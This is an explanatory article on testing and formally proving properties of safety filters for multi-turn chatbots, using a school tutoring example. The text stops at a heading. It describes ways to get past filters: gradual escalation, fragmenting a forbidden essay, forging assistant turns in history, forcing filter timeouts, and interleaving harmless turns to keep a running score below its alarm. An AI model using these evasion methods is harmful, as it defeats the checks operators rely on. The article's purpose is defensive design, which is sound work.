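# Testing and formally verifying safety filters in multi-turn conversations with language models

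## What is a safety filter, and why are long conversations hard for it?

A safety filter is a component outside a language model that checks what users send and what the model produces, and blocks whatever breaks a stated policy. It is also commonly called a guardrail, guard model or safeguard. Companies that run chatbots use filters because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not make it refuse all of them. A filter can be a simple list of forbidden phrases, but many are neural-network classifiers, often small language models themselves, that developers train on examples of permitted and forbidden text.

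Most filters judge one message, or one message and its reply, at a time. This makes long conversations hard for them, because an attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages, none of which is objectionable on its own.

### The path of one message

A school might offer its pupils a tutoring chatbot that must not write graded essays for them. When a pupil sends a message, the application passes it to an input filter and, depending on the result, either stops or forwards the message to the model with the conversation history. The history contains all earlier turns, each made up of one user message and the model's reply. The model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. An output filter then judges the reply, and the application either delivers it or replaces it with a stock refusal. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such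 filters, defines a filter as a function that returns "allow" or "block"; on "block", a safe reply R′ replaces the model's reply R. It also lists a position between input and output, where the filter works on the model's internal state during generation.

A filter classifies a message, but the application decides what to do with the result, so even a perfect classifier blocks nothing if the application only logs its verdicts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an input classifier that only supplies a signal, and the application can then allow the message, block it, ask for clarification, reroute it, log it or call in a human. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a request that the classifiers decline can go to another of the company's Claude models, depending on the policy area.

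A filter that reads only the input or only the output can miss harm. An input filter acts before there is a reply, so it cannot catch harm that, as *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) notes, emerges only during generation. An output filter that reads only the reply lacks the request that explains it. If the pupil pastes in the assignment and asks for "a letter to a friend" that covers every point of it, the reply on its own is a chatty letter about the French Revolution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) paired an input-only classifier with an output-only one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could get past that pairing with replies that made sense only beside the request. It moved to an exchange classifier, which judges the model's output together with the input and context that produced it.

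A filter can also act too late, because many chatbots show the reply while the model is still writing it. *HaloGuard 2.0* gives each token its own probability of being unsafe so that the application can cut the stream, but by then the user has already read the text before the cut. Anthropic tells developers to discard partial output after a refusal, but the application has to do this because the classifier does not. An application can instead hold back the whole reply until the filter has checked it, but the user then has to wait longer.

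### Why the model counts as untrusted

"Untrusted" is a term from computer security. Here it means that a claim about the filter has to hold whatever text the model produces. In the notation of *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), the model $\mathcal{M}$ randomly draws an output $y$ given the prompt $x$, and the user receives $y' = \mathcal{G}(y)$, where $\mathcal{G}$ is the filter. The filtering step does not rely on $\mathcal{M}$ behaving well. This caution is reasonable. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) starts from the premise that alignment, the training that teaches a model to refuse, cannot fully prevent jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to get around the refusals. And because the model samples its replies, a prompt that drew a harmless answer in testing may draw a different one later.

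In practice, developers keep the model's own refusals alongside the filter. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection as layers of one approach. So when a test conversation ends without harm, the tester still has to find out which layer prevented the harm. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes classifier refusals from failed input checks and from the model's own refusals. Wang and colleagues define two rates for the same reason: the share of attacks that the filter passes as safe, and the share that gets past both filter and model and produces harm. If the model is well trained, the second rate can be low even with a useless filter, but it may rise when someone changes the model.

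A filter that stays outside the model can't use information about what happens inside it. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) raises this objection and also argues that by the time a filter checks the reply, the attack has already succeeded. The second claim is too strong, since an attacker gains nothing from a harmful reply that the filter blocks. Cunningham and colleagues and OpenAI have both added classifiers that do use internal information, by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. These classifiers make the filter less independent of the model. Developers who replace the model must retrain the classifier, and a claim about the filter becomes partly a claim about the model.

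### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A classifier usually returns a score, say between 0 and 1, and the application blocks anything that scores above a threshold. In an invented example, a tester runs 10,000 conversations through a filter, and 200 of them are harmful.

| | Filter blocks | Filter allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless conversations | 49 | 9,751 | 9,800 |

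The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the filter lets through, here 20 out of 200, or 10%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it blocks, here 49 out of 9,800, or 0.5%. Some papers give recall instead, which is one minus the miss rate. If the classifier stays the same, raising the threshold never increases the false alarm rate and never reduces the miss rate. Developers need a better classifier to lower both rates at once.

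Both rates depend on a judge, the person or model that decides which conversations were harmful, so the judge's mistakes affect them. They also depend on whether the unit is a conversation or a turn. The table counts conversations, and a filter that decides at every turn has several chances in each conversation to catch an attack or interrupt an innocent user.

Harmful conversations are rare in ordinary use, so even with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, most of the conversations this filter blocks are harmless. If one in 10,000 is harmful, a million conversations contain 100 harmful ones. The filter blocks 90 of those and about 5,000 harmless ones, so roughly 98% of its blocks are mistakes. Developers therefore often decide how many refusals they can tolerate and accept the resulting miss rate. In an early comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that the filters refused 0.1%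 of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

### How harm builds up over many turns

*Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo, 2024) defines a conversation as an alternating sequence $\langle u_1, m_1, \dots, u_n, m_n \rangle$ of user messages $u_i$ and model replies $m_i$, and uses $h_i$ for the history up to turn $i$. A turn-level filter computes its score from $u_i$, $m_i$ or both, while a session-level filter also uses $h_{i-1}$.

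In their harmless example, a user asks for the capital of France, learns that it is Paris, and then asks, "What is its population?" The second question has no definite meaning without the previous turn, and its wording would be the same if "its" referred to something the policy protects. References to earlier turns are ordinary English, so a filter cannot treat them as suspicious.

Gradual escalation moves a conversation towards a forbidden result by steps that each look acceptable. The pupil asks what makes a good opening, then for an example on some other topic, then for one on her own topic, then for a slightly longer version, and a dozen turns later she has her essay. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) distinguishes two processes that can produce this: the aim of the conversation may drift from harmless to forbidden, or the aim may stay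 the same throughout while repeated reframing makes the model less likely to refuse. The attacker need not have a plan. In February 2023 the journalist Kevin Roose had a long conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot that, as Burden and colleagues recount, began as a standard exchange and reached fantasies about hacking and misinformation only after a series of probing questions.

In fragmentation, the user splits the forbidden task into parts that are each acceptable alone. Our pupil could ask for notes on five separate points, in any order, and join them in her word processor. The finished essay never passes through the application, so an output filter has no complete essay to detect. Personal information can leak in the same way. A company chatbot that must not reveal the winner of a staff prize before the ceremony might give away the winner's department, then the year they joined, then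 the floor they work on, and any colleague can work out the name.

The history may also be false. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the basic interface to the Claude models is stateless, so the application sends the full history with every request, and the earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude. Developers have good uses for this, but if the tutoring application lets the pupil's browser supply the history, a pupil with some technical skill can insert a turn in which the chatbot has already confirmed that the teacher allows full drafts. The threat model, which states what an attacker can do, see and repeat, should specify whether she can do this. Keeping the history on the application's own server prevents forged assistant turns, but the pupil can still type an invented school rule into an ordinary message, where it stays in the history and can influence every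 later reply.

Mishra and colleagues offer a definition that covers all these cases. A session $S$ with turns $t_1, \dots, t_n$ shows conversational risk accumulation if three conditions hold: the session as a whole violates the policy; every turn scores below the turn-level threshold, so that $\max_i g(t_i) < \tau$; and some scoring function $G$, with access to the earlier turns, reaches its own threshold $\theta$ at some point in the session. The definition is useful, but it depends on the score $g$ and the threshold $\tau$, so a better turn-level filter reduces the number of sessions that qualify even if users behave the same way. The condition on $G$ also rules out very little. If the violation can be identified from the transcript, a function that returns the right answer at the last turn satisfies the condition. Whether anyone can build a $G that works, and does so before the last turn,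 has to be tested. Several existing filters take the whole conversation as input, and tests of how much that helps have given mixed results.

### Three claims in one sentence

"This filter makes the application safe" bundles together three claims that can fail separately.

Mediation is the claim that the filter reads everything that passes between user and model and that the application enforces its decision. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), called this complete mediation, meaning that the system must check every access to every object. They also warned about designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. An application that clears a message at turn 3 and never rechecks it is relying on a remembered result, although turn 9 may have changed what the message means. Mediation over many turns also requires the filter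 and the model to read the same history. If the filter gets only the last few turns and the model gets them all, an attacker can put the important part of the attack in an earlier turn.

Recognition is the claim that the filter, given the text, blocks what the policy forbids. The miss rate measures how often this fails.

Adequacy is the claim that the policy covers the harm that matters. A filter can perfectly enforce an inadequate policy. For example, the school's policy forbids essays but doesn't cover graded mathematics. Real policies also contain rules for purposes other than preventing harm. Anthropic's classifiers, for instance, decline requests for help with building competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict.

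The three claims together leave no gap. Suppose harmful content reaches the user. Either the filter never judged it or the application ignored the verdict (event $B$), or the filter allowed content that the policy forbids (event $E$), or the policy permits the content in spite of the harm (event $A$). Hence

$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(B) + P(E) + P(A).$$

This bound is sound, and it implies that reducing the smallest term does little to tighten it. But the probabilities depend on who is using the application as well as on the filter. An adaptive attacker, who chooses each step after seeing how the system answered the last, will look for whichever term is largest.

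Whether fragmentation is a failure of the policy or of the filter depends on how the developers worded the policy. If the policy is "no reply may contain an essay", five replies with one paragraph each comply with it, and the policy is inadequate. If it is "no conversation may supply an essay", the same five replies violate it, and the filter has missed the violation. Many developers write policies about messages or replies, and they may not have noticed that this was a choice.

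### Proved, measured, argued

A claim is proved when it follows by logic from stated assumptions. In the tutoring application, for example, one could prove from the program code that no reply appears on the pupil's screen unless the output filter returned "allow" for exactly that text. Only one function sends text to the screen, only one line calls that function, and the program reaches that line only after the filter has returned "allow" and with the text unchanged. The proof assumes that the school runs the same code that was analysed, and that no other channel, such as an error message or a saved copy of an old reply, leads to the screen. Proofs like this suit small components. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, an entry from the American government's catalogue of security controls, specifies a "reference monitor" that is tamperproof, always invoked and small enough for complete analysis and testing.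 The code that routes messages can meet that description, but a neural classifier with billions of parameters is far larger. The same proof would also hold for a filter that allows everything, because it shows that every reply must pass the filter, not that the filter can recognise unsafe replies.

A measured claim rests on tests and comes with a stated uncertainty. In the table, the filter's miss rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6.6% to 14.9% (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions). The interval covers only chance variation in sampling. It assumes that the 200 harmful test conversations are a random sample of the harmful conversations the school cares about, which is false when an attacker adapts to the filter. Measured claims are also easy to misread. Cunningham and colleagues found that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. That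 figure includes justified flags, so false alarms make up at most 0.05% of the traffic. It doesn't measure the miss rate, for which they used red-teaming, where people try to break the system.

A claim is argued when it rests on reasons that neither a proof nor a test can replace. Adequacy is usually argued because, as Saltzer and Schroeder explained, preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and to prove it "one must demonstrate that every possible threat has been anticipated". Burden and colleagues conclude that nobody can compute the remaining risk in practice either. They write it as a sum over users, conversations and outputs, where each term multiplies the harm an output does by the probability of that kind of user, of that conversation given the user, and of that output given both. The space of users and conversations is vast and often undefined, and the number of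 terms grows exponentially. The school therefore has to argue that its policy is adequate. It might claim that the policy covers the cheating that matters, because teachers drew up the list of graded work and pupils do all their graded mathematics in class. A parent could defeat this argument by pointing out that lab reports also count towards the grade and that pupils write them at home. No test of the filter against the essay policy would have revealed this gap.

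## Which properties of a filter can be proved as for ordinary software?

Mediation means that every text goes through the filter and that the application acts on the filter's verdict. Because this property concerns ordinary program code, engineers can prove it with the methods they already use for operating systems and network protocols. The proofs in this section treat the classifier as an unknown function and must hold whatever verdict it returns.

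### The reference monitor

A reference monitor checks every attempt to use a protected resource. Computer security has used the term since the early 1970s. The monitor must be invoked on every access, tamper-proof, and small enough to verify. Size matters because nobody can confirm the first two requirements for a program too large to analyse.

In a chat application, "every access" means every way the model's text can reach the user. Besides replies, many applications also ask the model for a conversation title, suggested follow-up questions or a summary to send by email. A developer who adds such a feature later may forget to route its text through the filter.

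"Tamper-proof" means that neither the user nor the model can change the filter's code, threshold or stored data. A rule in the model's own instructions is not tamper-proof. As *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out, the model receives the rule in the same input as the text it should control, so that text can override the rule. The check must run outside the model, but this is not enough, because a model used as a monitor still reads text that the agent controls. For example, a pupil could write "the teacher has approved this text" for the classifier to read. Engineers can protect the classifier's files against changes, but only tests can show whether such a sentence changes its decision.

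*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) proposes controlling AI agents with a monitor that is small enough to verify. The monitor uses no model to make its decisions, so it is a fixed function of one string. A school that wants to block essays can't do this, because it needs a model to recognise an essay. But it can separate the classifier from a small program, here called the gateway, that moves the text and enforces the classifier's verdict. The gateway can meet all the requirements of a reference monitor.

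### Policies that a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and stops the program before a forbidden step. He wrote an execution as a sequence of steps $\sigma$ and found that the policy must meet three conditions:

1. The policy judges each execution on its own, by a predicate $\hat P(\sigma)$ that is true or false for that execution.
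2. Nothing that happens later repairs a violation. If $\hat P(\tau)$ is false for a finite execution $\tau$, it is false for every continuation of $\tau$.
3. Every violation shows up after finitely many steps. If $\hat P(\sigma)$ is false, it is already false for some finite beginning of $\sigma$.

A policy that meets all of them is a safety property. Schneider's example policy forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". In the second state, it stops the program if the program tries to send a message.

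The school's rule that no conversation may supply an essay is also a safety property, if each message or reply counts as a step. Once the last paragraph of an essay has arrived, later messages can't undo the violation. "Every pupil eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because a pupil who has waited any finite time might still get an answer.

Keeping information secret is a harder problem. Suppose a company's chatbot must not reveal who won a staff prize, and it answers "No" to every wrong guess and "I can't comment" to the right one. The second answer contains no name, and it gives the winner away only because the chatbot would have answered differently if someone else had won. Whether the secret leaks therefore depends on other possible conversations, which a monitor has no access to. Schneider proved that no monitor of the kind he studied can enforce this type of policy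 exactly. A monitor can only enforce a stricter policy, such as refusing all questions about the prize.

Stricter policies can block acceptable output. In the extreme case, a monitor that stops everything enforces every safety property, and *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) notes that a sound guard may block every output. Requiring transparency as well as soundness rules this out. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), call a monitor sound if everything it lets out obeys the policy, and transparent if it leaves unchanged, or replaces with an equivalent, whatever already obeyed the policy. Transparency is relative to the written policy. If the policy is "the classifier's score stays below the threshold", the gateway can be transparent even when the classifier often flags harmless text.

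### Stopping, suppressing and inserting

Schneider's monitors can only let a step through or end the run. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, described monitors that can also suppress a step or insert one of their own. In the notation of their 2005 paper, where $Q$ is the set of the monitor's states and $A$ the set of possible actions, the simpler monitor has the transition function

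$$\delta: Q \times A \to Q \cup \{\text{halt}\},$$

and the edit automaton has

$$\delta: Q \times A \to Q \times (A \cup \{\cdot\}).$$

The dot means that the monitor suppresses the program's action and outputs nothing. An action in place of the dot means that the monitor inserts that action into the output before handling the program's own action. The stock refusal is inserted this way.

Suppression also allows the monitor to delay output. It can suppress a series of actions until it can tell whether the series is acceptable and, if it is, insert the whole series. For example, the school might require every reply that quotes the textbook to end with a page number. After the quotation but before the page number, even a correct reply breaks this rule. A filter that can only pass or stop each word would have to stop the reply there, while a filter that holds the reply can wait for the page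 number.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that monitors that can only stop a run, and must leave valid output unchanged, can enforce exactly those safety properties that allow empty output and for which a program can decide whether any finite output complies. If every run ends, edit automata, which can also suppress or insert output, can enforce any property that meets these two conditions, even if it is not a safety property. Applications cap the length of replies, so every reply ends, and a gateway that holds back each reply until it is complete can enforce any such property on it.

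The benefit stops at the end of the turn. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot wait for the answer to an email before deciding whether to send it. The same is true of a chatbot's reply, because the pupil has to read it before she can write her next message. A filter that recognises at turn 9 that five separate paragraphs make up an essay can withhold the fifth, but she already has the other four. To prevent a violation that builds up over several turns, the filter must therefore act before the step that completes it.

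*Kairos* (2026) applies holding to AI agents. It keeps file changes in a staging area and can delay messages to outside parties, since these can't be taken back once sent. It doesn't hold the agent's replies to its own user, because harm in the text of those replies is outside its scope. That text is the main source of harm for a chat filter, so the gateway described below holds it.

### A gateway in seven states

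The school's gateway handles one message at a time. In the table, $h$ is the conversation history and $y$ is the reply the gateway is holding.

| State | What the gateway does | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | adds the pupil's message to $h$ and deletes any old $y$ | Screen input |
| Screen input | sends $h$ to the input filter | Generate on "pass", otherwise Block |
| Generate | sends $h$ to the model and waits for the complete reply | Hold |
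| Hold | stores the reply as $y$ and shows nothing | Screen output |
| Screen output | sends $y$ and $h$ to the output filter | Release on "pass", otherwise Block |
| Release | shows $y$ and adds it to $h$ | Receive |
| Block | shows a fixed refusal and adds it to $h$ | Receive |

"Otherwise" covers a verdict of "block", an error, an answer in the wrong format and no answer at all.

The property to prove is that whenever the gateway shows model-generated text $y$ while the history is $h$, the output filter has already returned "pass" for the pair $(y, h)$. The fixed refusal is exempt because the developers wrote it and know what it contains. This is a safety property in Schneider's sense because a violation is visible at the moment of release and nothing that happens later can undo it.

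There are infinitely many possible texts, but the proof depends only on whether the output filter has passed the held text with the current history. Let $c = 1$ if it has and $c = 0$ otherwise. Any change to $y$ or $h$ sets $c$ back to 0. Seven states and two values of $c$ give 14 combinations. The gateway starts in Receive with $c = 0$, and following every arrow in the table from there reaches only seven of them, which are Release with $c = 1$ and the other six states with $c = 0$. No path leads to the forbidden combination, Release with $c = 0$. The gateway returns to its starting combination after each turn, so the result holds for conversations of any length.

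Programs called model checkers carry out this search automatically for much larger machines. If they reach a forbidden combination, they print the path that led to it. A small change to the gateway can create such a path.

### Timeouts, streaming and retries

Suppose the classifier is sometimes slow, and a developer adds a rule that the gateway releases the reply after two seconds without a verdict. This adds an arrow from Screen output to Release that leaves $c$ at 0, and the proof fails. Microsoft documents this behaviour for the content filter in Azure AI Foundry. If the filter is down or too slow, the request "will still complete without content filtering". The response carries the ordinary success code, and only an error message in a separate field shows that the filter did not run. An application that checks only the success code will show unfiltered text, but it can restore the property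 by reading this field and withholding the text when the error appears. If the filter takes longer on longer texts, a user may be able to cause the timeout by pasting in a lot of text.

Developers have a reason to let text through when the filter times out, because otherwise the chatbot becomes useless whenever the filter fails. Schneider showed that a monitor cannot guarantee service within a fixed number of seconds by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. But when the time runs out, the gateway can still promptly show the pupil the refusal instead of the answer she wanted, and the safety property still holds.

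Streaming breaks the property if the user sees words before the verdict. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a library that completes all checks before it shows output, unless developers switch to streaming and accept that violating text may appear briefly. Amazon's Bedrock service scans each chunk before sending it, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026), but it also offers an asynchronous mode that sends chunks first. Once developers enable streaming with output checks in NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit, it sends each chunk to the user before checking it by default, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. The default chunk size is 200 tokens, so the user may see about 150 words before the first verdict.

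A gateway that scans every chunk before release guarantees only that each window of text passed its check. With NVIDIA's default sizes, each check covers the 200 new tokens and the last 50 of the previous chunk. No check covers more than 250 tokens of the reply, so a 700-token essay is never checked as a whole.

A stricter gateway checks the entire reply so far each time a chunk arrives. It requires the reply to pass at every chunk boundary, which is a safety property for any classifier. This takes more computation unless the classifier can reuse earlier work. For ten chunks, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 chunks' worth of text instead of ten. The gateway can also stop harmless replies, because a real classifier may flag half a sentence and pass the complete one. The stream then breaks off, whereas a gateway that held the whole reply would have released it. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds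 for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) assumes, by contrast, that once the beginning of an output is harmful, every continuation is harmful too.

Retries can bypass the filter in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose the filter passes a reply at turn 7, but the connection drops before the pupil sees it. The application asks the model again and gets a different reply. If the application has recorded only "turn 7: passed", it skips the check and shows the unchecked reply. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about relying on remembered results in this way. The gateway avoids the error by storing the verdict with a fingerprint of the exact text and history, and checking that the fingerprint still matches just before release.

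The comparison also helps when a pupil has the same conversation open in two browser tabs. A message from the second tab can change the history after the filter has passed a reply for the first tab. The table excludes this case because the gateway accepts messages only in Receive. But a real server handles many requests at once, so the developers have to enforce that rule with a lock on each conversation.

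### One history for filter and model

The property refers to "the current history", and over many turns the accuracy of that history must be proved separately. Schneider's theory assumes that the monitor's input matches what the program does and that the program cannot write to the monitor's memory. Many chat filters keep no memory between turns and instead reread the transcript each time. The transcript then serves as both input and memory, so anyone who can edit it can change both.

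The simplest way to guarantee that the filter and the model read the same transcript is to build the model's input once and pass it to both, including the hidden instructions and any documents the application has looked up. If two parts of the program each assemble their own version, a proof has to show that the versions agree after every change to either part. If the application replaces old turns with a summary, the model reads the summary, so the filter must read it too.

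Every assistant turn in the history should be a text that the gateway showed in this conversation. If the history stays on the server and only Release and Block can add assistant turns, this follows from the table in the same way as the main property. Applications that let the browser keep the history can attach to each turn a code computed with a secret key from the text, the speaker, the conversation's number and the previous turn's code. The proof then relies on the cryptographic assumption that a pupil cannot make a valid code without the key, so she cannot add an invented turn or move a real one into another conversation. She can still drop the last few turns and continue from an earlier point to get another reply and another verdict, unless the server also records how far the conversation has got.

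A user may also be able to forge an assistant turn inside a single message, without touching the stored history. Before the model reads a conversation, software turns it into one sequence of tokens, with special markers where each speaker begins. Forgery is possible if the software converts a marker typed by the user into a real one. Developers can prove that their code never produces these markers from user text. The user can still make false claims about the conversation in plain words. Microsoft lists "including false conversational content" among the attacks that an optional classifier looks for, but how well the classifier detects it has to be measured.

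Truncation is a problem when the filter accepts less text than the model. A classifier that reads 8,000 tokens, used with a model that reads 100,000, may silently drop the start of a long conversation. If $M_n$ is everything the model reads at turn $n$ and $F_n$ is everything the filter reads, the requirement is

$$M_n \subseteq F_n \quad \text{for every turn } n,$$

with the order and the speakers preserved. A gateway can meet it by cutting the history once, to a length that suits both, before either reads it. It should count the length in the filter's tokens as well as the model's, because the two may divide the same text differently. It can also end the conversation when the limit comes close.

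Even then, the pupil may have access to more of the conversation than the filter does. If the filter and the model both drop turn 2, she can still read the paragraph from that turn on her screen. To enforce a rule about what a conversation supplies in total, the filter needs a record of everything the user has received. A similar problem arises when the harm is spread over several conversations.

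### Exact rules and inexact translation

Engineers can prove more about monitors that use explicit rules instead of a classifier. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents one for AI agents that run commands on a computer. In its example, the monitor lets an agent upload a report to an outside website, but blocks the same command after the agent copies a confidential inventory into the report. Each file carries a label, "public" or "sensitive", and copying passes the label on, so the monitor also blocks the upload if the agent first copies the inventory through several temporary files.

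The rules are written in Lean 4, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and the proofs use the same definition that runs. Sistla and colleagues proved, among other things, that no combination of other policies can bypass a required one, and that a refused action leaves the monitor's state unchanged. These guarantees depend on parts that a user has to trust, including the operating system's kernel, the network proxy, the Lean compiler and the step that turns low-level computer events into actions such as "copy" and "upload". That step is deliberately cautious. If a program reads file A and then writes file B, the monitor assumes that A's content went into B. In Sistla and colleagues' own tests, the monitor blocked every attack within its scope, with false alarm rates of 2.3% and 5.0% on two benchmarks. The scope excluded, among others, attacks that do harm through meaning alone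 and break no rule about where data may flow.

Most harm in a chat is of that kind, but labels can still protect a secret. The company with the staff prize could keep the file with the winner's name out of the model's input until the ceremony. Its engineers can prove that the file stays out by analysing the code that assembles the input. If the name reaches the model in no other way, a colleague cannot extract it, however many questions she asks. Unlike the original policy, this stricter one is a safety property, but it prevents the chatbot from helping to organise the ceremony.

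Dialogue-flow rules are closer to ordinary conversation. NeMo Guardrails, as *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* describes it, runs programmable rules over an application's dialogue flow. A developer might write a rule that after a request for a full draft, the chatbot offers an outline and asks what the pupil has written so far. Engineers can check a set of such rules as they would the gateway, as a machine with states and arrows, and show that no path leads from "asks for a full draft" to "writes a full draft". But this check doesn't cover how the system decides that a message such as "could you just join these bits up for me?" is a request for a full draft. NeMo Guardrails uses a language model or a comparison with example messages to decide. If the decision is wrong, the chatbot can follow every rule and still write the full draft.

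Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of Amazon Bedrock, apply formal logic to the claims in a reply. A customer supplies a document containing rules, and software translates it into logical formulas. A language model later translates each question and reply into the same notation. A solver, a program that decides whether formulas can all be true together, then checks the reply against the rules.

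Suppose the school's rules say that homework up to three days late carries no penalty if the teacher has granted an extension, and that all other late homework does. Let $d$ be the number of days late, $e$ "there is an extension" and $p$ "there is a penalty":

$$(1 \le d \le 3 \wedge e) \to \neg p, \qquad (d \ge 1 \wedge \neg(d \le 3 \wedge e)) \to p.$$

A pupil writes that her homework is two days late and that her teacher "said it was fine", and the chatbot replies that there will be no penalty. Let $d$ be the number of days late and $e$ mean that the teacher granted an extension. If the message is translated as $d = 2$ and $e$, the reply follows from the rules. If it is translated as $d = 2$ and $\neg e$, the reply contradicts them. If it is translated only as $d = 2$, the reply neither follows from the rules nor contradicts them, because it is true with an extension and false without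 one. The solver is right in all three cases, but the result depends on whether "said it was fine" means an extension, which no theorem about the solver can establish. The solver also doesn't check whether the teacher said it. In a longer conversation, the remark may have come many turns earlier, so the translator also needs the complete history.

When Amazon made the feature generally available in August 2025, it advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy". This is the company's own best-case figure. It was measured rather than proved, because it includes the translation, so customers would have to measure it again on their own rules and their own users' language.

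### The theorem

For a gateway that passes all these checks, the result has the following form. Let $C(y, h)$ be the verdict that the output filter returned for reply $y$ with history $h$. Then, in every possible run,

$$C(y, h) \ne \text{pass} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the gateway never releases } y \text{ with history } h.$$

The theorem is that if the classifier flags an output, the user never receives it. This assumes that the running code matches the code in the proof, that no other channel leads to the user, that nobody can alter the gateway's memory, and that the filter read the same history as the model. The theorem assumes nothing about the user or the model, so it holds at every turn of a conversation, even against an adaptive attacker.

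"It" in that sentence means a text together with a history. If the classifier flags a paragraph at turn 7 but passes it at turn 9, after the context changes, the gateway may then release it without contradicting the theorem. Developers could keep a list of blocked texts and refuse them for the rest of the conversation, but changing one word would be enough to get past an exact comparison, and comparing texts by meaning would need another classifier.

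In the bound $P(\text{harm}) \le P(B) + P(E) + P(A)$, $P(B)$ is the probability that harmful text reaches the user unjudged or against the verdict. As long as the theorem's assumptions hold, $P(B)$ is zero. The theorem does not change $P(E)$, because $P(E)$ depends on whether the classifier flags the right things.

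## Does a filter work better when it remembers the conversation?

A session-level filter can distinguish a pupil's first request for "one more paragraph" from her fifth, but a turn-level filter can't, because it always gives the same verdict on the same text. Adding the history need not make a filter less accurate, since a filter could ignore it, but real classifiers don't, and some miss far more harm when given more text.

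*NEXUS* (2026) offers the cleanest comparison because it tests the same monitor for tool-using AI agents with and without memory. Of 95 unsafe sessions, the monitor caught all with memory and none when it judged each step alone. Neither version raised a false alarm on 25 harmless sessions. The memory holds the data exposed so far, the permissions collected, a count of repeated unsafe attempts and the total cost. But the sessions are hand-written, and their categories, such as escalating privilege and repeated unsafe intent, closely match the items in the memory. The test therefore shows that missing memory caused these failures, but it doesn't measure how the monitor would perform on attacks that someone else designed.

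Harm in a chat rarely takes the form of a permission or a file name, so a chat filter can instead keep a running score for the conversation, reread the whole transcript at every turn, or read a shortened version of it.

### A running score

Suppose a turn-level filter has a threshold of 0.5. In an invented attack, eight turns each score 0.3, and the filter passes all of them. A session-level filter could add up the scores:

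$$S_0 = 0, \qquad S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + s_n - 0.2), \qquad \text{alarm if } S_n > 0.55.$$

Here $s_n$ is the score of turn $n$, and 0.2 is an allowance for ordinary conversation. Each turn of the attack adds 0.1, so the sum is 0.5 after turn 5 and 0.6 after turn 6, when the alarm goes off. The maximum keeps the sum from falling below zero, so an attacker can't delay the alarm with a long innocent opening. Statisticians call this method CUSUM, for "cumulative sum", and factories use it to detect small, lasting changes in a production process.

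Suppose a history teacher uses the same chatbot to prepare model essays for her class. Each of her turns scores 0.25 because it resembles what the policy forbids. Each turn adds 0.05 to the running total, which reaches 0.55 at turn 11 and sets off the alarm at turn 12. In general, if every turn scores $s$, the allowance is $k$ and the alarm level is $h$, the alarm comes at the first turn $n$ for which $n(s-k) > h$. Any conversation that stays above the allowance eventually sets off the alarm, so the filter detects slow attacks but also raises more false alarms as conversations get longer.

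The developers could raise the allowance to 0.25, which keeps the teacher's sum at zero. The attack then adds only 0.05 per turn and would need twelve turns to set off the alarm, but it has only eight. If they also lower the alarm level to 0.22, the filter catches the attack at turn 5 and never interrupts the teacher. This works because the invented scores are constant. If the teacher's scores vary at random around 0.25, her sum rises and falls and will eventually cross any alarm level. A higher allowance makes these false alarms rarer but also slows detection.

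The allowance also lets an attacker avoid the alarm. With the original settings, a turn that scores 0 lowers the sum by 0.2, which cancels two turns of the attack. A pupil who asks about football after every second step therefore keeps the sum at or below 0.2. Removing the allowance prevents this, but then every long conversation eventually sets off the alarm.

An average cannot replace a sum, because it does not rise as turns with the same score accumulate. Corll (2026) proved this for weighted averages in *Peak + Accumulation*, so eight turns that each score 0.3 average 0.3, just as one would. Corll's alternative starts from the highest turn score and adds at most 0.45, depending on the share of turns that match a list of suspicious phrases. It adds more if the matches are of several kinds, the scores keep rising or the user keeps sending nearly the same message. Because the formula uses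 a share instead of a count, length alone does not raise the score. However, harmless turns lower the share, and harmless opening turns did this in 15 of the 54 attacks that the formula missed.

The formula caught 534 of 588 attacks and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations, a miss rate of 9.2% and a false alarm rate of 1.2%. Corll had built nearly all the attacks from sentences in the categories that the phrase list covers. The formula caught nothing in two other collections, whose attacks use innocuous language. A running score can amplify weak signals from the turn-level classifier, but if every turn scores zero, the sum is also zero.

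*THRD* (2026) grades every request from 1 to 5 and passes the grades to a component that combines them over time. One version of its instructions tells the grader to consider both a harmless and a harmful reading of each request, and to give the lower grade unless concrete evidence supports the harmful one. This should reduce false alarms, but it may also remove the weak signals that the component needs to detect a gradual attack, because an attacker who escalates gradually chooses steps that have a plausible harmless reading.

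### Rereading the whole transcript

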